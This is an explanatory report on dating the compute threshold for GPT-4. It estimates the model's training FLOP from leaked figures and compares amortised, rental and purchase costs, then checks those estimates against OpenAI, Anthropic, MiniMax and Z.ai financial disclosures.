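# Does hardware set the date of frontier language models? Dating the compute threshold for GPT-4

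## Training compute, its cost and what "feasible" means

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers make one by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a large body of text. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 took roughly 2e25 operations (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). Better chips have lowered the price of arithmetic for decades, so one can ask in which year someone could first afford an effort of that size, and whether that year explains why GPT-4 appeared in 2023 and not in 2013 or 2033. The answer depends a good deal on how one counts the operations, what price one puts on them, and whose budget one has in mind.

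### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists mainly of parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. In a training run, a cluster of computers processes text split into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. For each token, the program makes a forward pass, in which it uses the parameters in a series of multiplications and additions to predict what comes next. It then makes a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction. After some hundreds of billions of tokens, the predictions are good enough to produce fluent text.

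A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the final training run. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster.

The total follows from the number of parameters and the number of tokens. In the forward pass each token takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks such figures, gives the reason: every layer of the model needs two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass, one for the effect of the layer's own parameters on the error and one for the effect of its inputs. Two and four make six:

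training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) makes this calculation for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4 by almost three years. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14e23 FLOP. The calculation leaves out attention, the step that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, because attention typically took less than 10% of the total compute in the models studied.

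A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a fraction of its parameters, and the rule should count only that fraction. Trinity Large, an open model, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts its training compute at 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure thirty times as high, above GPT-4's. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then trains on the ones that score well, must be counted separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the factor of 6 for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, it adds a forward pass to generate the answer and another to run it through a reference model, for a total of about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token generated.

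Developers often keep the parameters and tokens to themselves. The hardware then offers another way to count:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists GPT-3 as running on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days, at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Multiplying these figures again gives 3.14e23 FLOP. Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 trillion FLOP/s, so utilisation was about 20%. The match between the two counts may be only weak confirmation, because the 14.8 days could simply be the total FLOP divided by the chips' combined speed. OpenAI measured both of those quantities, but the paper does not list the running time among the measured ones.

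Chips run below their rated speed because memory supplies data more slowly than they can process it, because thousands of chips have to exchange results over a network, and because the work never splits perfectly evenly. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, says large runs usually achieve 30–50% of the rated speed, a share called utilisation. A chip may also be several times slower with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. If a researcher has to assume only the utilisation, Epoch AI trusts the result to within a factor of three either way. Further ambiguity widens the margin to a factor of ten. If the chips and the running time are also guesses, the margin is about a factor of thirty, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4 in this group.

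### Three prices for the same run

There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate what a model cost to train, and they produce very different figures. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for each.

Purchase cost is the full price of the chips, servers and network that must be in place before the run begins. Amortised cost is the value the hardware loses during the run, plus the cost of energy. Hardware loses value mainly because newer chips do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth about 72% of its price after one year. Their formula treats the decline as a straight line and charges about 32% of a chip's value for each year of use. Rental cost is the hourly price on a cloud platform multiplied by the hours used.

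*Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* (Liu, 2023) gives round figures for the A100, the Nvidia chip that followed the V100: $15,000 to buy, $2 an hour to rent, and a rated speed of 3e14 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP would take about 970,000 chip-hours, or 111 chip-years. Adding Cottier and colleagues' mark-ups for servers and networking roughly doubles the price of each chip, to $30,600 installed.

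| Measure | Calculation | GPT-3's compute on new A100s | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | installed price × chip-years × 0.32, plus energy | about $1.1 million before energy | What does the run cost a company that owns the cluster and will go on using it? |
| Rental cost | hourly price × chip-hours | about $1.9 million | What does a customer without a cluster pay? |
| Purchase cost | installed price × number of chips | about $41 million for a 30-day run | How much capital must somebody put down first? |

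These proportions are typical. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues examined, rental prices gave about twice the amortised cost, and buying the hardware cost 10 to 100 times the amortised figure. For GPT-4, they estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a purchase cost of $800 million. Rental prices may be unreliable for the largest runs in any period, because a customer can rent ten thousand connected chips only if somebody has already bought them, and large developers mostly own their machines or negotiate private terms.

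All three measures also understate the cost of developing a model, because they cover only one successful run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, including experiments and failed attempts, and that research staff account for 29–49% of the total cost, including their equity. The final run can also go badly. When engineers at Meta trained OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, on 1,024 A100s, uninterrupted training would have taken about 33 days. It took three months, with some ninety restarts, and Liu reckons that such problems multiply the computing bill by two or three.

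### The affordability condition

A run becomes affordable when

budget × FLOP per dollar ≥ compute threshold

where the compute threshold is the training compute that one assumes a given class of model to need. FLOP per dollar is the price-performance of the hardware, and the affordability date is the first date on which the condition holds for a stated budget.

The date this condition gives is imprecise. If the budget stays fixed and price-performance improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues use for depreciation, a threefold error in the compute threshold moves the date by about three and a half years, and a tenfold error moves it by seven. The choice of price matters more. In the GPT-3 example, a dollar buys 2.9e17 FLOP at amortised cost and 7.6e15 at purchase cost, a factor of 38, which moves the date by eleven years. The budget therefore has to be of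 the same kind as the price. A company's yearly capital spending should be compared with purchase cost, and a single project's budget with rental or amortised cost.

The choice of chip can matter just as much. Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, put a petaFLOP/s-day (a day's work at 1e15 FLOP/s, or 8.64e19 FLOP) at about $1,000 on data-centre V100s without the special circuits that speed up neural networks. On a $1,000 gaming card with those circuits, it came to $25. He doubted that a real project could reach the lower price, since otherwise GPT-3 would have come much sooner. The same doubt applies to any threshold date based on the cheapest chip on the market.

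Purchase cost also depends on training time, since half as many chips can do the same work in twice the time. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* describes a model, published by Epoch AI in 2022, of how long a run is worth making. In the model, developers with a fixed deadline pick the starting date that gives them the most FLOP per dollar. If they start early, they are stuck with old chips, and if they start late, they have little time left. With hardware improving at the rate above and nothing else changing, the best run lasts 1/0.32 years, or about three years. In that time, some 36 A100s, costing $1.1 million installed, could in principle have produced GPT-3's compute. Rising budgets and better methods also reward a later start, so they shorten the best run further.

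### Three senses of "feasible"

In the weakest sense, a GPT-4-sized run was feasible in a given year if machines existed that could have done it. Even then, having enough chips is not sufficient, because they have to work together. Jones remarked in 2020 that networking 500,000 V100s is a very different challenge from networking 500. He also found that the hardware needed for GPT-3 came to about 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a quarter. A run a hundred times larger would therefore have taken about a whole quarter's output.

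"Feasible" may also mean that some state or giant company could have paid for the training. Jones roughly estimated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Compared with that, the estimated $5 million of computing in GPT-3 was negligible, and a billion-dollar run was conceivable. Three years later, Liu estimated that $1 billion was about 5% of a large technology company's yearly capital spending and thought such companies could spend up to $10 billion. He argued that they could pay for training beyond that only if the models earned money in use.

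In its most demanding sense, "feasible" means that someone would in fact have committed the money, and an organisation able to pay may still choose not to. In the discussion under Jones's post, a commenter asked why Google, where researchers had invented the design behind GPT-3, had not already trained such a model. The commenter suggested a mundane reason, that engineers may only learn to train a model of a trillion parameters by first training one of a hundred billion. The writer Gwern replied that Google's laboratories could easily have found the chips and the money but lacked "the courage of their convictions", because their leaders did not believe that simply enlarging a model would keep making it more capable. Gwern was an outsider inferring what those leaders believed. On either account, Google lacked knowledge of some kind, but money would fix only the engineers' inexperience, by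 paying for the intermediate models.

A hardware overhang is a period in which enough hardware exists to build a capability but nobody has built it. Jones defined the term more narrowly. He had transformative AI in mind, and he counted a period as an overhang only if the cause was that no one had realised the thing was possible. The broader definition leaves the cause open, which is useful for investigating the cause. The length of an overhang still depends on what "feasible" means. It may be years longer if counted from when the machines existed than from when a company could have paid for them.

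### The argument that hardware sets the date

The case for hardware as the thing that dates a model rests on three premises.

1. A capability needs a fairly fixed amount of training compute.
2. The price of computation and the available budget fix the date at which that amount becomes affordable.
3. Once it is affordable, the model follows soon after.

Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, support the first premise. Liu sets out the best-known one, from Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, its average error in guessing the next token, from the number of parameters and training tokens alone. So for a given training recipe, reaching each level of loss takes a minimum amount of compute. The premise fails to the extent that recipes improve, as GPT-3 illustrates. According to the same law, the best use of its 3.14e23 FLOP would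 have been about 56 billion parameters and 950 billion tokens, a third of the parameters and three times the text that GPT-3 used. A model trained in those proportions could have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 40% of the compute and no new chips, though the fit is rough and loss is only a stand-in for ability.

There are therefore two targets, which are easy to confuse. A GPT-4-scale run uses about as much training compute as the original GPT-4 did, and a GPT-4-level model performs about as well as the original did. A training run can meet either target without meeting the other. Given a budget, hardware prices are enough to date the first. Dating the second also requires knowing how much compute each year's methods would have needed, since developers could use only methods that had already been discovered, whatever their budget. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the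 European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that compute is the best measure of a model's likely capability available before the model is in use. But they advise regulators to use it to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, because better algorithms make it increasingly hard to tie a number of FLOP to a specific level of ability. They add that the link between capability and pre-training compute has weakened now that models also gain from longer computation while answering and from text written by other models.

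A budget that changes independently of hardware would count against the second premise. At the rate above, a company that decides to spend ten times as much can afford the same training run seven years earlier, without any change in the chips. If spending on the largest runs has grown faster than price-performance, then spending decisions explain most of the timing. The budget figure also has to come from something other than GPT-4, such as what companies were paying for other large projects. Using what OpenAI spent on GPT-4 would be circular, because GPT-4 would always appear to become affordable at about the time OpenAI trained it.

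The third premise would be weakened by a long overhang, in which a model arrives long after it becomes affordable. It would also be weakened by a model that arrived well before its supposed date, since somebody must then have paid more, or needed less compute, than the calculation assumed. A delay can have causes other than hardware. Jones considered whether text might run short, since a GPT-3 a thousand times larger would need 10 trillion tokens, and concluded that the world's books alone would exceed that. Had he been wrong, the lack of text would have delayed such a model even if hardware was cheap. Arrival on time is weaker evidence for the premise than it looks, because methods and commercial interest were growing over the same years as the hardware. "Soon" also has to mean something longer than the uncertainty in the date. If the compute threshold is known only to within a factor of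 three, a model that appears two years after its affordability date can't be called early or late.

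## GPT-4: how much compute it took and what it cost

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. In its technical report of March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders derived the usual estimate of about 2e25 FLOP from details that leaked in the summer of 2023, and most of the cost estimates rely on the same details.

### What leaked

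In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software project, replied that he might have heard the same. His reply is weak corroboration. Chintala also guessed that people in the field were passing such information around, so both men may have heard it from the same source.

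In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account behind a paywall, and its details soon appeared on Twitter. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) credits "many sources" but names none. According to The Decoder's summary of the leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, mostly in 16 experts of roughly 111 billion each, and every token passes through two experts. Training used about 13 trillion tokens and cost around $63 million. SemiAnalysis also reported that the run used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days.

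GPT-4's speed gives some support to one part of this account, that the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. To generate a token, a chip has to read every parameter in use from its memory. Patel and Wong calculate that even a server with eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100, could not run a trillion-parameter model fast enough for a quick reader if every parameter were in use. OpenAI ran GPT-4 at reading speed on the older A100s, for six cents per thousand tokens. So if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, it almost certainly uses only some of them at a time. But a much smaller model could have been just as fast, so the speed doesn't confirm that GPT-4 is that large.

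### Two ways to the same total

The hardware count from the previous section needs four numbers:

25,000 chips × 312e12 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The only public input is the A100's speed, which Nvidia rates at 312e12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. The chip count and the run length come from the leak. The 35% utilisation is an assumption, towards the low end of the usual 30–50%.

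The other count uses parameters and tokens. Two experts contain 222 billion parameters, and the leak adds about 55 billion that all tokens share, for the attention step. That makes roughly 280 billion in use for each token:

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4e26, more than six times too high. The 13 trillion tokens include repeats, since OpenAI reportedly went through its text twice and its code four times. Repeats should be counted here because a second pass over a text takes as much arithmetic as the first. According to the leak, OpenAI also used another 2 trillion tokens to teach the model to read images, which would add about 15% if the same number of parameters were in use.

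The two totals agree almost exactly, but they come from the same leak, and somebody may have calculated one set of numbers from the other. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a later SemiAnalysis article, gives some reason to suspect this. It puts GPT-4's training at 2.15e25 FLOP over 90 to 100 days, as before, but on about 20,000 A100s. That total requires a utilisation of 34% with 25,000 chips and 42% with 20,000, both of which are believable. But the total stayed the same when the chip count fell by a fifth, so it was probably calculated from the parameters and tokens.

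### How far off it could be

Every input to the hardware count changes the result in proportion, so the effect of a mistake is easy to see.

| Change to the hardware count | Training compute |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2e25 FLOP |
| Utilisation of 30% | 1.9e25 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 3.2e25 |
| Utilisation of 20%, as for GPT-3 | 1.3e25 |
| 20,000 chips | 1.8e25 |
| 10,000 chips | 9.0e24 |
| 90 days or 100 days | 2.1e25 or 2.4e25 |

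Some people who follow the subject also cite the low figure of 10,000 chips. A cluster of that size would have needed about six and a half months to reach 2.15e25 FLOP, even at 40% utilisation. The architecture matters about as much as the hardware. If GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, as Hotz claimed, and each token used two of them, training on 13 trillion tokens would have taken 3.4e25 FLOP.

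Epoch AI's "speculative" label carries a far more cautious margin, a factor of about thirty in either direction. As a 90% confidence interval, this runs from about 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The bottom is only twice GPT-3's compute, and the top is ten times what 25,000 A100s could do in 95 days at their full rated speed. Values near either end are possible only if the leak is entirely wrong.

The label may also overstate Epoch AI's uncertainty. Epoch AI's list of models trained on more than 1e25 FLOP gives GPT-4 as 2.1e25 and labels it "low-precision", reserving "speculative" for models about which even less is known, such as Claude Opus 4. Anyone who accepts the outline of the leak can reasonably assume an uncertainty of a factor of two or three. At the usual rate of hardware progress, a factor of two shifts the affordability date by about two years, while a factor of 31 shifts it by almost eleven.

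A few sources outside the leak provide weak checks on it. Patel and Wong write that OpenAI wanted to scale up a hundredfold from GPT-3, which would mean 3.1e25 FLOP. Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4e24 FLOP, which is less than the 1e25 Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least 1e25 FLOP. If the 40% figure is also correct, GPT-4 used at least 2.5e25 FLOP. However, Inflection may have relied on the same leaked figures as everyone else.

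Epoch AI does not seem to have changed its estimate since then. The list gave 2.1e25 in mid-2025. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still used Epoch AI's database figure and a run of 90 to 100 days. No revised cost estimate seems to have appeared either.

### What the money figures cover

Published and rumoured costs for GPT-4 run from $40 million to $800 million. They differ mainly in what they include.

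| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $40 million | The hardware's loss of value during the final run, plus energy |
| $60 million | Rent for the final run, at the rate for a long commitment |
| $90 million | The hardware's loss of value over the whole development, with experiments |
| Over $100 million | Sam Altman's public remark, with no breakdown |
| $400 million | Purchase of the chips alone |
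| $500 million | Purchase of the cluster, plus staff and power while OpenAI made the model |
| $800 million | Purchase of the cluster, with a higher allowance for servers and network |

The purchase figures all start from the same 25,000 A100s, which cost $375 million at $15,000 each, roughly the $400 million in the table. Cottier and colleagues add servers and networking, which brings the cost to $30,600 per chip and $766 million for the cluster, close to the $800 million they publish. Other breakdowns put the chips at about 70% of the hardware cost, which implies $536 million for the same cluster. That share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 85%, and at 50% the cluster would cost $750 million. The gap between $500 million and $800 million therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about the price of servers and networking. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2022 are the main evidence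 for the lower figure.

The $40 million also follows from the leaked numbers. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow three months for delivery. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the run began in about May, when the chips had been losing value for 21 months. At their rate of depreciation an installed chip was then worth about $17,400. The run took 25,000 chips for 95 days, or 6,500 chip-years, and each year used up 32% of the starting value:

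$17,400 × 6,500 × 0.32 ≈ $36 million

Adding energy brings the total to about $40 million. The 90% interval for this type of estimate is 0.3 to 4 times the central value, so the true amortised cost could be from $12 million to $160 million.

If anything, $40 million may be low. The amortised method gave low estimates for both models for which Cottier and colleagues found independent figures, though two small models are limited evidence. For Meta's OPT-175B, the cost worked out from the engineers' logbook is $1.98 million, and the amortised estimate was $700,000. For BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, the final run's share of the project budget was about $1.2 million, and the amortised estimate is given as $800,000 in one passage and $900,000 in another. Their estimates from cloud prices were closer for OPT-175B but too high for BLOOM.

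Running 25,000 chips for 95 days takes 57 million chip-hours, so the leaked rental figure of $63 million implies a price of about $1.10 an hour for each chip. At the $2 an hour that Liu uses for an A100, the same run would have cost $114 million.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may have meant the cost of more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues put the total compute for developing a model at about 2.2 times that of the final run, which raises GPT-4's amortised hardware cost to $90 million. Across the four models they studied this way, hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, and staff made up most of the rest. Those proportions imply that GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop. Altman's "more than $100 million" is consistent with both that range and the cost of renting hardware for the final run at $2 an hour, so it doesn't show which he meant. None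 of these figures includes the cost of the data-centre building or of acquiring training data.

### Whether to charge GPT-4 for the whole cluster

The widest gap in the table, between rent of $60 million and an outlay of $500 million or more, reflects a dispute about method. Those who count the whole cluster argue that a customer gets a rate like $1.10 an hour by signing up for years, and must keep paying after the model is finished. Three years' rent for 25,000 A100s at that rate comes to about $720 million, nearly what Cottier and colleagues estimate for buying the cluster. Because the contract lasts for most of the hardware's useful life, it is closer to a purchase than a rental. On this view, the $60 million covers only the first few payments, and nobody could have obtained the machines for that amount alone.

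The strength of the argument depends on whether customers have to commit for so long. Cottier and colleagues asked several cloud providers for quotes and found that negotiated prices could be well below the public ones. They concluded that the three-year rate is close to what developers would pay on average, even for a shorter commitment. If that also holds for 25,000 connected chips, much of the obligation disappears. It may not hold, because a provider that builds a cluster of that size for one customer will want to know who will pay for it in the second year. The comparison with a mortgage is also a little too strong, because the provider still owns the chips after three years, and at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, they keep 38% of their value.

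Critics of the whole-cluster method object that the machines were not only for GPT-4. The cluster's price of half a billion dollars is about eight times the rent for the final run, so charging all of it to GPT-4 implies that seven-eighths of the computing went into preparation. Cottier and colleagues think that development as a whole takes at most about four times the computing of the final run. The cluster also has other work to do after training. If OpenAI uses it for six months of experiments, three months of training and then nine months of answering users' questions, a fair charge to GPT-4 would be half of the $375 million for the chips, or $188 million. Patel and Wong argue that running a popular model for users costs several times as much as training it.

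The best reply is that nobody knew this when they had to commit the money. A used A100 might even sell for more than it cost if language models turn out to be profitable, but if they don't, it loses most of its value just when its owner wants to sell. Training runs also need repeating, a new service does not keep 25,000 chips busy on its first day, and a company that sells its cluster may be unable to buy another for the next model. These practical losses push the real cost above the depreciation formula's estimate, though hardly as far as the full purchase price.

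OpenAI trained GPT-4 on machines that Microsoft owned. Microsoft had to pay for the cluster, and OpenAI had to pay Microsoft to use it. A low and a high cost figure for the same run can therefore both be correct, each for a different company.

Someone repeating the run would pay the amortised cost if they owned a cluster, or the rental cost if they didn't. The amortised cost of $40 million is also suitable for comparisons with models from other years. An organisation that has to work out the recipe itself should expect to pay the development cost, which is well over $100 million on these estimates.

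For the first run of a given size, purchase cost is the figure to use when asking how early GPT-4 could have appeared. Using it raises the cost from $40 million to $800 million, a factor of twenty, which delays the date the run becomes affordable on a fixed budget by about nine years. The purchase price soon stops mattering for repeat runs. Lee estimates that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month, and Microsoft had bought those machines for other reasons.

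## What company accounts reveal about training compute

The usual estimates of GPT-4's training compute go back to a single leak, and company accounts are one of the few ways to check them. OpenAI paid for the computing and Nvidia sold the chips, so both companies' accounts reflect the run. Converting dollars into FLOP is easy given the price of a chip-hour, but working out how much of the spending went into the final run is much harder, because the same chips also run experiments, train other models and answer users' questions.

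### OpenAI's computing bill for 2022

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. In January 2023, Fortune published leaked, unaudited projections of OpenAI's expenses for 2022, which Futurism repeats. They put computing and data at $416.45 million, staff at $89.31 million and other operating costs at $38.75 million, for a total of $544.5 million.

At 35% utilisation, an A100 running for one hour performs

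312e12 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 3.9e17 FLOP

What the whole bill could buy then depends on the hourly price.

| Price per A100-hour | Chip-hours for $416.45 million | FLOP at 35% utilisation | Multiple of GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 416 million | 1.6e26 | 7.8 |
| $1.50 | 278 million | 1.1e26 | 5.2 |
| $2.00 | 208 million | 8.2e25 | 3.9 |

The leaked rental cost of GPT-4 implies about $1.10 an hour, so $1 to $1.50 is a plausible range for a large customer with a long contract. At those prices, the bill would have covered GPT-4's final run five to eight times. Assuming that all the money went into that run would have set the compute threshold far too high and, at the usual rate of hardware progress, put the affordability date five or six years too late.

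Much of the gap may be payment for the 270 days of the year when the final run wasn't using the chips, since a customer with a long contract pays for those days too. Over a full year, GPT-4's 25,000 A100s provide 219 million chip-hours, which cost $241 million at $1.10 an hour, or 58% of the bill. At $1.90 an hour, the cluster would have used up the whole bill. This assumes that the cluster was ready in January 2022. If Microsoft finished it later, OpenAI must have spent more of the money on other machines.

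OpenAI would have used the chips for experiments and failed runs for part of the year. With Cottier and colleagues' ratio of 2.2, GPT-4's whole development took about 4.6e25 FLOP, less than half of the compute that the bill would cover at $1.50 an hour. Their highest ratio, about four, would account for only three-quarters of that compute. OpenAI was also working on other models.

The conversion from spending to FLOP overstates how much computation the money bought. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, because chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers look for bugs. If the chips averaged 20% utilisation over the year instead of 35%, the money would have bought only 6.2e25 to 9.4e25 FLOP.

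Serving users probably explains little of the gap in 2022. OpenAI already sold access to GPT-3, but it didn't have a mass audience until ChatGPT launched at the end of November. Data may not explain much either. One reported payment for data was about $200,000, which is too small to matter, although OpenAI could have made larger undisclosed purchases.

The price is more troublesome because OpenAI bought its computing from Microsoft, which was also an investor. An investor can pay for its stake partly in credits for its own cloud service, and the accounts then depend on the dollar value the two companies give each credit. If they used a price close to the public one, say $2 an hour, the gap shrinks to a factor of four. If Microsoft gave a deep discount, the same dollars bought more computing and the gap grows.

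Multi-year contracts add a problem of timing. A company may pay in one year for machines it will use in the next, and accountants may spread the cost of one year's work over several. An outsider who sees only a single line for "computing and data" can't tell which of these happened.

### Why revenue is a worse guide

Revenue was a very poor proxy for OpenAI's computing bill in 2022, although revenue figures become public more often than computing bills. Fortune (2023) reported that the company lost about $540 million that year. Subtracting that loss from expenses of $544.5 million implies revenue of less than $5 million. This estimate is unreliable because the loss is rounded and the expenses are projected, but even $50 million in revenue would have covered only about an eighth of the computing bill, leaving investors to pay the rest.

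At $1 per A100-hour, $5 million buys about 2e24 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. By August 2023, according to the same Fortune report, OpenAI was earning $80 million a month, or nearly $1 billion a year. A year's revenue at that rate would buy 3.8e26 FLOP, about 18 times GPT-4's training compute. An estimate based on these figures therefore rises almost two-hundredfold in a year, although OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before that year began.

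The ratio of revenue to spending on computing can keep changing after a company has customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, earned $0.40 for each dollar of computing in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. An analyst who applied the early 2025 ratio to mid-2026 revenue would have overestimated Anthropic's computing about fivefold. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its computing in a given quarter depends on what managers expected at least a year earlier, while its revenue depends heavily on current demand.

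Revenue is useful for judging a company's future budgets, because investors are more willing to finance a large cluster when sales are growing. Spending is a better starting point for estimating the compute used in a run that has already taken place.

### Where OpenAI's money went in 2024

For 2024, Epoch AI started from more detailed figures in press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The company reportedly spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving users, and an amount on research that it spread over "multiple years" in its accounts, with $1 billion falling in 2024. Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research computing. It combined training and research as research and development (R&D) because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them.

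It then estimated the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, a much larger successor to GPT-4, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of those ranges (about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) give a cost of about $390 million. For the other models, it calculated the cost of the chip-hours needed to perform their estimated FLOP.

| Use of OpenAI's computing in 2024 | Estimated spending | Share of total |
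|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The final runs thus made up about 10% of R&D computing, though the exact percentage is uncertain. If OpenAI spreads its research costs over three years, R&D computing rises to $6 billion and the share falls to 8%. The uncertainty about GPT-4.5's cost affects the share much more. Its final run cost $130 million if all three inputs are at the low end of Epoch AI's ranges and $1.2 billion if all three are at the high end, which would put the share at 4% and 26% respectively. All three are unlikely to be at the same end, and even at the high end, other work would have taken about three-quarters of the spending on R&D computing.

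The underlying figures are also unaudited, and they include projections for the last quarter of 2024. Audited accounts leaked later. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, which matches the forecast in Fortune (2024), and costs of $12.48 billion. An earlier estimate from anonymous sources, which *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* (2024) relays, had put operating expenses at $8.5 billion. That is almost a third lower, though the two cost figures may not cover the same items.

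The audited accounts list $7.81 billion for R&D and $2.65 billion for "cost of revenue", the expense of providing the product to customers. Both lines are large enough to include Epoch AI's figures for computing as well as staff and other expenses. The accounts are therefore consistent with Epoch AI's breakdown but don't confirm it, because neither line reports computing separately.

### Whether the 10% applies elsewhere

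One company in one year is limited evidence. Denain and Wu found two more cases when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies had to disclose how much they spent on computing for R&D. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the compute used in their final training runs.

They reversed the earlier calculation, converting a model's FLOP to chip-hours and then to dollars. They used the speed of the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Under those assumptions, a dollar could buy between 1.8e17 and 8.3e17 FLOP, an almost fivefold range. They assumed a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating text. The article gives this utilisation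 as 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix, so the costs of models that relied on reinforcement learning are especially uncertain.

Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, to allow for the delay between paying for a model's development and releasing it. Final training runs took 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D computing and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent. MiniMax's higher share depends on a single video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the research on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only what it paid outside providers, so its actual R&D computing was probably larger.

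These shares allow a rough check on estimates of GPT-4's training compute. If the final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of OpenAI's $416.45 million in 2022, it cost $40 million to $94 million. At $1 to $1.50 per A100-hour, that buys 1.0e25 to 3.7e25 FLOP. The usual estimate of 2.1e25 lies in the middle of this range. Apart from the type of chip and the rough price, the calculation uses none of the leaked details about GPT-4's hardware or architecture, so the agreement gives the estimate some support. That support is weak because the shares come from later years and from companies with several models, and in a year without a large run the share could be close to zero.

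If nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D computing went to finding out what to train, much of the money spent on a first model pays for that knowledge. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original spending. If so, final runs should take up a larger share of computing at companies behind the leaders. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's is about the same, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

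The final training run does not necessarily grow in line with the budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Yet it estimates that GPT-5, the main model of 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Someone who relied only on the accounts would have inferred a much larger run.

### The listing documents of autumn 2026

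A company must publish a prospectus, called an S-1, before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and it covers computing in more detail than any earlier account from a leading American developer. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

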